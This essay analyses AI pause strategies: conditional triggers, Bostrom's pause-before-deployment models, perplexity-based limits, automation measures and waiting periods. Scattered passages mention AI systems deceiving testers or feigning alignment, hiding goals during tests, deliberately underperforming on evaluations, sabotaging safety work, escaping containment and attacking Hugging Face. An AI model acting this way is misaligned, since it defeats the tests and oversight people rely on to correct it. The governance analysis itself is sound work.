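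A pause could also create an "overhang", where developers make rapid progress afterwards by using everything that accumulated during it. The author expected this to matter less for a late pause, because AI progress would have slowed by then. So far progress has sped up instead, and METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled.

### Distant and movable triggers

A conditional pause with a distant trigger can become an excuse for inaction. One participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for a dangerous model before starting talks will be too late. Supporters of conditional pauses can reply that a legislature could pass the rule now, with the halt itself taking effect only when the trigger is met. This is a good answer in principle, but by February 2026 Karnofsky thought that nobody had come close to passing a law that required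 pausing in stated circumstances. The EU code is at best a partial exception, because each company writes its own criterion.

Critics blame the strategy itself. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter guessed that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into tests and company policies instead of efforts to persuade governments to slow AI directly. Others thought this was an exaggeration, and Karnofsky replied that campaigns to slow AI had not made much progress either. But one defender of the company policies conceded that their success depended heavily on their becoming law, and that this now looked extremely unlikely. Months later, after the Hugging Face incident, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic themselves called for regulation.

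Companies can also redefine a trigger as they approach it. A commenter in the same discussion argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Karnofsky defends Anthropic's revision by arguing that the old promise was distorting the company's judgement. Announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have greatly damaged Anthropic, with little benefit to the public. He felt strong pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed them, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such an incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk.

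This argument is convincing against letting a company decide whether it has reached its own trigger, but much less so against having a trigger at all, because an outside body could make the decision and apply the same rule to rivals. Karnofsky himself agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies. An immediate pause avoids arguments about when to start, but developers who want to resume could still argue about when it should end.

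### Conditions that someone might have written in 2020

The hardest argument for people who want to wait for certain conditions before pausing is that AI may already have met reasonable ones. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what conditions a cautious person might have listed in 2020, such as an AI system that behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned, one that broke out of containment in a toy example, and one that showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have now done all of these or come close. The essay concludes that developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the developers have fully implemented them. On this view, doubts about individual cases don't matter much, because a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

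The Hugging Face attack strengthens the argument because it was far more than a toy example. But nobody committed to this list in 2020. Someone who writes it today knows which conditions models have met, and a real list from 2020 might have included conditions that models have still not met. Some of the listed conditions also turned out to be poor signs of danger. For example, a program that books flights can act as an agent to some degree, but few people would now halt AI development because of it.

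People stopped treating simple agents as a reason to pause because they learned from experience that many are harmless. They have also stopped treating deception and escape as reasons to pause, but nothing researchers have learned since 2020 has removed the original worry, which was that a system that deceives its developers or breaks out of its restrictions may be impossible to correct once it is powerful enough. A weak model that deceives its testers may do no harm itself, but it is a warning about stronger models with the same tendency. If people have merely got used to such behaviour, a supporter of conditional pauses has good reason to think that a trigger has already been reached.

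The proposed condition for lifting the pause is harder to defend, because safety researchers disagree so widely about the danger that waiting for them to agree on safeguards could turn the pause into a permanent ban. A regulator would need a condition that developers could meet without unanimous approval from researchers.

Before its models reached the most demanding thresholds, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Anyone who proposes a conditional pause should therefore write down the trigger and the reason for choosing it. If the developer later wants to change the trigger, outsiders can then check whether that reason still applies.

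## Developing quickly, then pausing before deployment

Bostrom would pause as late as possible, between building AGI and releasing it at scale, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would build the system quickly, then stop to study it and make it safer. He expects the best pause to last months or a few years. Much of the danger would remain, and in many of his examples the probability of catastrophe at launch is still above 10%.

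### The expected burst of safety progress

The timing model behind the stopping risk assumes that developers could launch today and that safety improves at a constant pace. Bostrom's two-phase model drops both assumptions. Phase 1 is the time until AGI exists, which he sets at 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. Phase 2 is the pause, and the decision-maker chooses its length.

During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know how the final one will work. Bostrom assumes that their work cuts the risk by 5 or 10% a year. Once AGI exists, they can confine the actual system, look for ways it fails, adjust its weights and use its abilities to speed up their own research. He therefore expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress as researchers use up the easier ideas. The table assumes that a system enters the pause with a 50% risk.

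| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 2% | halves every 34 years |

The burst in the first stage removes only about 30% of the risk, because progress at the rate of 70% a year lasts just 0.3 years. The share of the risk that remains is 0.3 to the power 0.3, or about 70%. The first two stages together remove slightly less than half of the risk.

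The best pause in the model is short because further work reduces the risk more slowly while ordinary deaths continue at 2.5% a year. In the first month, researchers cut a 50% risk by about 5 percentage points. By the start of the third stage the risk is 26%, and a whole year of work lowers it by only 1.3 points. Bostrom also discounts future years by 3%, which further favors a short pause.

### How long the pause should last

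The next table shows the best pause in three of Bostrom's eight scenarios. AGI already exists in the first two, which differ only in whether the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year in the third stage. In the last, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 10% a year both until then and in the third stage. The starting risk is the probability that a launch today would cause a catastrophe. The figures in brackets are the risk that remains at launch, calculated from Bostrom's rates.

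| Starting risk | AGI now, 5% in the third stage | AGI now, 10% in the third stage | AGI in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months (3.5%) | 3.6 months (3.5%) | 1.5 months (2.5%) |
| 20% | 1.3 years (10%) | 1.3 years (10%) | 3.6 months (8%) |
| 50% | 1.3 years (26%) | 4.1 years (19%) | 1.3 years (15%) |
| 80% | 6.3 years (32%) | 6.3 years (25%) | 3 years (21%) |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because that is when Bostrom assumes progress slows. If he had made the second stage two years long, several of the 1.3-year pauses would probably be longer. He advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. His general advice, to keep working while progress is fast and launch once it slows, depends less on exactly when he assumes each stage ends.

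The 1.3-year pause in Bostrom's tables depends on counting only people now alive, so a reader who wants to protect future generations can't use it, even if the burst happens as he expects. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder aims instead for humanity's long-term survival. He accepts a launch risk of at most about 1% if that risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. With the rates in the first table and a starting risk of 50%, his rule gives a wait of about 78 years and a launch risk of 4.7%.

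### Hurrying to reach the pause

The "swift to harbor" half of the slogan comes from a version of the model in which the decision-maker can also shorten Phase 1. Suppose AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. At the normal pace, the best launch date is 5.3 years from now, with a risk of 8.2%. If developers could build AGI immediately, the best launch date would be 1.3 years from now, with a risk of 10.5%. They would lose five years of ordinary safety research but get the burst of safety progress much sooner.

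The benefit to people now alive is smaller than it looks. At the actual death rate, about 250 million people would die of ordinary causes during the four years saved, while the extra 2.2 percentage points of risk amount to about 180 million expected deaths. A small additional risk from rushed work would cancel the difference of about 70 million.

The model includes no such danger. In it, the burst removes the same share of the risk whether researchers have had five years to prepare or none. Bostrom also accepts that the arrival date of AGI may be hard to change, because it depends on technical difficulty and competition. He thinks small changes in the length of the pause probably matter more than similar changes in the arrival date. The case for pausing before deployment is therefore stronger than the case for developing quickly.

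### Letting safety tests decide

In Bostrom's most elaborate version, unlike the earlier ones, the developer does not know how dangerous the system is. The developer considers seven starting risks equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the system's risk by another 20%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk at that moment. After each result, the developer updates the seven probabilities and decides whether to launch or keep working.

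Suppose, as a simpler case, that the developer thinks the current risk is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 90%. The chance of passing the test is then 90%, 80% or 10%, respectively. To apply Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. Because the starting probabilities are equal, the products after one pass are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.1. Dividing each of these numbers by their sum, 1.8, gives new probabilities of 50%, about 44% and about 6%.

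| Current risk | Before testing | After one pass | After three passes | After one fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 50% | 59% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% | 44% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 33% | 6% | 0.1% | 75% |

Three passes almost rule out the terrible system but barely separate the other two. Starting from even odds between 10% and 20%, the developer would need 19 passes in a row to be 90% sure that the risk was 10%. Under Bostrom's schedule, the developer could never be that sure, because the risk falls between tests, so both systems pass more and more often and each new pass provides less evidence. Even an endless run of passes would make the safer system only 63% likely. A regulator with a 15% limit could use these tests to keep out the worst systems, but not to tell whether a decent one complied.

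The tests also become less frequent. If AGI exists now and third-stage progress is 5% a year, tests take place after about 2 months, 7 months, 20 months and 6 years. The next is more than 10 years after that.

In the same scenario, the average pause is 1.4 years for a system with an initial risk of 1%, 4.9 years for one that started at 50%, and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. The tests therefore help the developer launch safe systems sooner and hold dangerous ones longer. But after 8.9 years, the system that started at 99% still has a risk of about 38%, and the developer launches it because further research is so slow that people would gain too little from waiting.

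Averaged over all seven starting risks, the pause in this scenario lengthens from 3.9 to 5.1 years with testing, and the risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. When third-stage progress is faster, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both cases, testing improves the expected value of the outcome by about 3 to 4%.

The pauses without tests, 3.9 and 6.3 years, are longer than Bostrom's earlier table implies. A developer who can learn nothing should act as if the risk were 50%, the average of the seven possibilities, and for that risk the table gives pauses of 1.3 and 4.1 years. The testing model may use different settings, so it is safer to compare its results with each other than with the earlier ones.

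A more serious problem is that real tests may not work this way. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence is likely to understand its situation well enough to hide its goals, or even how intelligent it is. If a system with a 90% risk could pass 80% of its tests by behaving well whenever it was watched, a pass would no longer distinguish it from a system with a 20% risk. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

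### Pausing when AI can do AI research

Developers could stop somewhat earlier, when AI can do most AI research but has not yet produced a superintelligence. The pause would prevent recursive self-improvement from outpacing safety work, and the automated researchers could help with that work. Anthropic has set a threshold near this point, at a doubling of research speed, but reaching it requires better security and monitoring rather than a pause.

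The risk remaining after such a pause would depend on how long the automated researchers could keep up their pace. Bostrom's constant-progress model illustrates this with a starting risk of 50% and the same discounting and risk aversion as in the two-phase model. If the risk kept falling by 50% a year, the best pause would last 3.6 years and leave a risk of 4.2%. If it kept falling by 90% a year, the best pause would last 1.6 years and leave a risk of 1.3%. In the two-phase model, progress starts almost as fast but soon fades, and the developer launches after 1.3 years with a 26% risk remaining. Someone who expects AI to do decades of safety research in a short time should therefore want a pause longer than 1.3 years, because it would achieve much more.

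The main difficulty is that people would be relying on AI systems of uncertain alignment to find flaws in similar systems, and might be unable to check the work themselves. Sabotage or a subtle error could make the measured risk fall while the actual risk stayed the same. An advantage of stopping at this point is that the automated researchers would be weaker than a superintelligence and probably easier to supervise.

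### Whether the burst would happen

Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst but no measurements of its size, and the rates of 70% and 25% are assumptions. The idea is plausible, since stronger models have already given researchers more to study. But researchers could learn that a system is dangerous without learning how to fix it. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving expects the most important answers to come too late (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, TIME, 2026).

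With a starting risk of 50% and no burst, so that the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's settings give a pause of 8.4 years. With the burst, and 10% progress in the third stage, the pause is 4.1 years. The risk at launch is about 20% in both cases, so in this example the burst mainly shortens the pause.

That time matters a lot to a company with competitors. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use up its lead on a voluntary pause, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he also writes that the leader is only a few months ahead. That may be just enough time for the first stage, which would cut a 50% risk to 35%. If a developer rushed to AGI hoping for a burst of progress, and progress turned out to be slow, it would have to choose between a very dangerous launch and waiting while others overtook it.

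### Danger before deployment

In Bostrom's models, a system can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. In practice, its developer would run it throughout the pause to test it and get its help with research. During that time, it might escape, sabotage the safety work or be stolen. Agents much weaker than a superintelligence have already attacked Hugging Face.

Even a modest risk of catastrophe from inside the laboratory changes the best length of a pause. Suppose a confined system starts with a 50% launch risk and also has a 5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe from inside the laboratory. After a pause of 1.3 years, the total risk from the laboratory and the launch is 31%, far lower than the 50% risk of launching at once. After 6.3 years it is 42%, because over the extra five years the laboratory adds much more risk than the slow research removes. The 5% is invented, but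 any substantial annual risk makes it unwise to keep a dangerous system running for years while progress is slow.

The developer could switch the system off, but then researchers could no longer study it in operation, which was the reason for pausing so late. It would be better to increase the system's abilities gradually and pause several times along the way. Bostrom mentions such gradual increases as part of the first stage. Pausing repeatedly would spread the pause over a series of weaker systems, making a failure at an early step less likely to be fatal.

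One reader of Bostrom's paper compared the strategy to driving at a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The comparison fits if nobody knows exactly where the edge is. A developer who is unsure when a system will become dangerous should stop well before the expected point, because stopping too late may be catastrophic, while stopping a little too early sacrifices some rapid progress.

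### Time to prepare

Moving quickly to AGI also leaves less time for work that has to be finished before it arrives. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends several examples of such work, including making sure that the politicians and executives with the most power over superintelligence are competent and accountable, building AI tools that help groups make better decisions, and removing bureaucratic obstacles to governments' use of advanced AI. It also recommends starting early to design institutions for new problems, including the rights of digital beings.

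A pause of 1.3 years would be long enough for some of this, such as testing decision-making tools, but very short for passing legislation or building a new regulator. Before the system exists, someone also has to have the power to order the pause and judge the test results, so that preparation can't wait for the pause. These needs count against speeding up before the institutions that the plan relies on are ready. They don't show that AGI should come as late as possible, because people may waste the extra years.

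### Better medicine during the wait

Bostrom argues for a short pause because of the people who would die during a longer one, but fewer would die if medicine improved without superintelligence. He tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the pause begins. With AGI available now, slow third-stage progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If people also discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, it grows to almost 15 years. If the death rate instead doubled, perhaps because AI had made war or biological attacks more likely, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years.

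Bostrom imagines a case in which the medicine doesn't exist yet, but people become confident that it will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today, and a launch 50 years from now might be best.

A reader objected that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a real gap, since the main tables leave the possibility out. Bostrom replied by suggesting that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late. That follows if only the most advanced models can help, but if existing models are good enough, biologists could keep using them during an earlier pause.

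Yudkowsky and Soares reject the trade altogether. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, they advise people who hope to escape death to sign up for brain preservation, which they think offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a chance at a cure. Brain preservation is speculative too, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain, but it endangers only the people who choose it.

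### Whether a stopped field would restart

Any pause could last longer than planned. Rerunning Bostrom's simple model during a pause gives a shorter wait each time, because the risk has fallen in the meantime. One reader had worried that it would give the same delay each time, so that the launch never came. People may be less consistent than the model, and Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off entering the cold water. Whoever is in charge at any given time might also be young and healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

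A different argument is that developers who pause might be unable to resume when they want to. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) attributes AI progress to Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, and in November the crisis around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, alarmed investors. On this view, a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress, with only Moore's law still contributing. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

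Häggström instead sees the danger in haste. He calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and he is angry that Bostrom put the argument for existing people first. He thinks Bostrom is still responsible even if he only worked out what one moral view implies, because politicians and executives may act on it. He worries in particular that the argument will encourage Amodei. This criticism is partly unfair to Bostrom, whose strategy includes a pause that Häggström's article hardly discusses. But in the models, reaching AGI sooner comes out better in many scenarios, so the complaint about haste is justified.

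Supporters of a pause can also reply that a halt, unlike extinction, is reversible. If investors left, the published research, many of the chips and most of the researchers would remain. wolajacy's own account suggests that the field would recover eventually. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $310 million in ten years, and far more companies and governments could afford it. One of Bostrom's readers doubted that even a collapse of civilisation would keep humanity from ever building superintelligence, since people would probably rebuild.

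Matuschak's *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an essay of the same name by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts. According to the summary, Grace thinks people in AI have come to treat slowing down as impossible without giving it much thought, although they are extraordinarily ambitious about what AI can do. A similar point applies to wolajacy's argument, since an industry that expects to build superintelligence should not assume that it cannot raise money a second time.

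The risk of a permanent halt matters less when launching is more dangerous. If launching now has a 50% risk of failure, a pause of 1.3 years might cut that to 26%. Without discounting, and with 1,400-year lives after a success, people can expect an average of 700 years if the launch goes ahead at once, about 1,000 if it follows the pause, and only 40 if the pause becomes permanent. Pausing is therefore better unless the chance of a permanent halt is above 31%. That threshold falls to 8% for the same pause with a starting risk of 20%, and to 1% for a 3.6-month pause with a starting risk of 5%. So people who think AI is already fairly safe have good reason to share wolajacy's worry, while those who think a launch would be about as likely to fail as to succeed should accept a considerable chance of never restarting.

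A long AI winter would have different effects from a permanent halt. On Bostrom's figures, about half of the people now alive would lose their chance of a much longer life if the winter lasted 30 years. On the impersonal view, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, such a winter would lower humanity's chance of survival by only about 3%.

The argument about momentum also applies much more to a pause now than to one just before deployment. wolajacy discusses stopping today, when the companies still need enormous investment to reach superintelligence. In Bostrom's late pause, the system already exists, and the developer could store it and return to it later even if funding for new models ran out. Investors would also have more reason to stay if they could see that the technology worked. But the late pause would be harder to keep, because the system would already exist and launching it would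 take little more than a decision.

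## What should start a pause and what should end it

Developers need to know when to begin a pause and when they may resume. A good trigger is more likely to go off for a more dangerous model, and developers can measure it before the danger arises. It also means the same thing at every company. Otherwise, a careful company may stop while a rival with an equally strong model continues. A good trigger is also hard to game, which matters because the company taking the measurement usually wants to continue.

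Training compute does well on timing and comparability, but it has become a poor guide to danger, as Anthropic's 2026 models show. In November, OpenAI proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses.

### How perplexity works

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a text continues with "heavy rain", and the model gave "heavy" a probability of 1/2 and then "rain" a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean, the usual average for numbers that multiply, is √(1/2 × 1/8), or 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that average, so here it is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

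Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a log-perplexity of 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to 0.69.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a part of its codebase that it excludes from the training data. The last two columns of the table follow from the first, assuming natural logarithms.

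| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Level where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences look small, but much of any program is easy to predict. Later gains probably have to come from the difficult tokens, where prediction depends on the code's purpose.

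### Pachocki's case for a common limit

Pachocki argues that pretraining produces abilities that nobody designed or foresaw. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, models became able to transform cybersecurity and mathematics, and it was not at all clear beforehand that this would happen at that level. A capability threshold works only for dangers that someone has thought to test for, while perplexity tracks the progress that produces the unexpected abilities. Perplexity also stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. The tests that researchers used on GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy for GPT-4.

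Pachocki is particularly worried that AI will discover much better ways to pretrain AI. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, after one upgrade, the models began to solve them one after another. He thinks research on pretraining could go through a similar change as soon as 2027, and that AI's contribution to alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

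He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He doesn't specify the first limit. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he wants shared standards for evaluating models that strong by the time developers first use them.

There may be little time to agree on a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The estimate rests on only 13 models. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape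 of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small amount of test data.

Perplexity has the advantage that a developer can measure it when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning turns the model into a useful agent. Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measurement helps forecast how strong the model will be. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses.

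It is harder to say how well a model's loss tracks danger. Unless someone can predict which capabilities will appear at a loss of 0.70, nobody can show that 0.70 is a better place to stop than 0.72 or 0.65. Equal reductions in loss also don't mean equal progress, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going on to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger leaps from one limit to the next.

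Companies' losses are hard to compare because companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one model splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the length of the text instead solves this problem, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting bits per byte, which does this. Companies would still need a common test. Microsoft could report a figure for its MAI-2 model, 0.819, that is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and has access to OpenAI's test data. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves have no common scale, so outsiders can compare only their shapes.

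### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They would apply the limits even to perfectly aligned AI, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

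Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. But an IQ score is relative to other people's scores, while OpenAI's figures are relative only to those of its other models. A log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't show how far a model surpasses an expert at persuading voters or running a company. A limit relative to people would therefore need further tests that people also take, and a rule for abilities no person has.

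### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why he would not base a limit on loss alone. His strongest evidence comes partly from OpenAI's models. IT之家 gives these figures. The capability score is an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
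| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki had already listed this weakness, noting that reasoning in written steps greatly improves a model's abilities without improving its perplexity.

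How serious the weakness is depends on where future abilities will come from. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity trigger would have registered little while models learned to reason and to act as agents. Since then, pretraining has improved quickly and the breakthroughs in mathematics have come over the same period, which fits Pachocki's view better. But many other things about the models also improved, so the timing is weak evidence that lower perplexity caused the breakthroughs.

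Kaplan also worries about what companies would do under such a limit. They could get more out of reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could also use the wait to find better ways to train models. Recent Claude models offer some support for the idea that pretraining is the safer route. On Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four, through 3.10 and 2.79 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models have become better at recognising tests, which could improve their scores without improving their behaviour. Four models from one company would be limited evidence even without this problem.

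His remaining objection is that companies could easily manipulate the measure. Developers normally compete to lower their loss, but under a limit they would want it to look high, which is easy to arrange. A company could take a tenth of the probability its model gives to every token and spread it over nonsense. This would add about 0.105 to the log-perplexity, raising a reading of 0.68 to nearly 0.79, without making the underlying model any less capable. An auditor with access to the model's weights could probably catch this, but someone who saw only published numbers could not.

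The two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests, since OpenAI also wants other evaluations and Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures. Kaplan's alternatives include an index of capability measured after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. A capability index would have caught o3, and any company can run the same benchmarks. However, the index is available later than the loss, models eventually score too high for the benchmarks to distinguish them, and a model may deliberately do badly.

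The obvious solution is a rule with several triggers, any one of which starts the pause. A limit of 0.88 on loss or 145 on the capability score would have stopped GPT-4.5 and o3 while allowing GPT-4o and o1. These limits were chosen with hindsight, and more triggers mean more false alarms. But a company would find it much harder to avoid every trigger while its models became more dangerous.

The rule would also have to apply before release. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and the one from November scores far higher than the strongest model the public can use.

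### Measuring automation, oversight and computing power

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, it makes sense to measure how much of the work of building AI is already done by AI. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that measure and two others: how well the company can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also published its current figures, which it plans to have outside evaluators monitor.

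The automation measure comes closest to a trigger. Its weakness is that the danger may grow slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Progress is then 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90%, twenty times at 95% and a hundred times at 99%. A trigger at 95% would leave little margin, even though people would still be doing some of the work, because each further percentage point would speed up progress much more than earlier ones did.

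The share is also hard to define. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If research consisted only of writing code, the formula would imply that progress was more than five times as fast as before, but METR found that its speed had only about doubled. Companies could also get different shares by counting hours, tasks or decisions. A company near its limit could have employees approve the AI's decisions and count those decisions as human work.

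Oversight is more useful as a condition for ending a pause than for starting one. How a company divides its computing power can show whether it is using a pause for safety work, though devoting a large share to safety research doesn't prove that the research has succeeded.

Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations to the state legislature would allow a cap on the computing power a company can devote to having AI do AI research. Such a cap wouldn't need a precise trigger, because it would restrain this research all the time. But an inspector would have to decide which work counts as AI doing AI research.

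Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, list the requirements for a workable definition. Restricting the activities it covers has to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to escape the rule, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but it would restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. They would drop its exemption for narrow safety work or for product development if inspectors found even this definition too hard to apply.

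### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposal of 30 November would start a pause when a company trains a model that advances the frontier, without measuring how dangerous the model is. The company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve later ones. Congress would make the wait compulsory, and a qualified agency could extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic has begun a trial with a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Safety work is exempt, so the company's researchers can use the new model from the first day to look for its own flaws.

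Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that split other atoms, and control rods absorb enough of them to keep the reaction from running away. The comparison is only partly right, because a waiting period puts more time between steps in AI ability without making the steps smaller, whereas a control rod reduces the number of further splits each split causes. The wait is more like the small share of neutrons that a reactor's fuel releases some seconds late, without which the reaction would change too fast for operators to control.

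The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it could not start on the next one until the wait was over.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A waiting period between AI generations has little effect until development becomes fast, and then it limits the pace sharply. Even if AI could build its successor in an instant, a 90-day wait would hold a company to about four generations a year. Unlike a trigger that depends on a test, a waiting period needs no forecast of when self-improvement will take off, and a model can't avoid it by hiding its abilities.

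Fourteen days is too short to have much of this effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he revised the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months and give outsiders more time to examine each model.

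In practice, the delay would be shorter than the table implies, because employees and older models could keep working on the next generation. The wait also doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is. It doesn't protect against the new model escaping or sabotaging the safety work it is still allowed to do, or against criminals stealing the model or misusing it after release.

The wording also leaves two gaps. Anthropic's 14 days begin "after training", so a company following the same rule could use a nearly finished model for research before the period began. It could also improve a model through many small updates and argue that none of them advanced the frontier. A law could close both gaps by starting the period when a model in training first passed a set level of ability, and by measuring the combined effect of updates.

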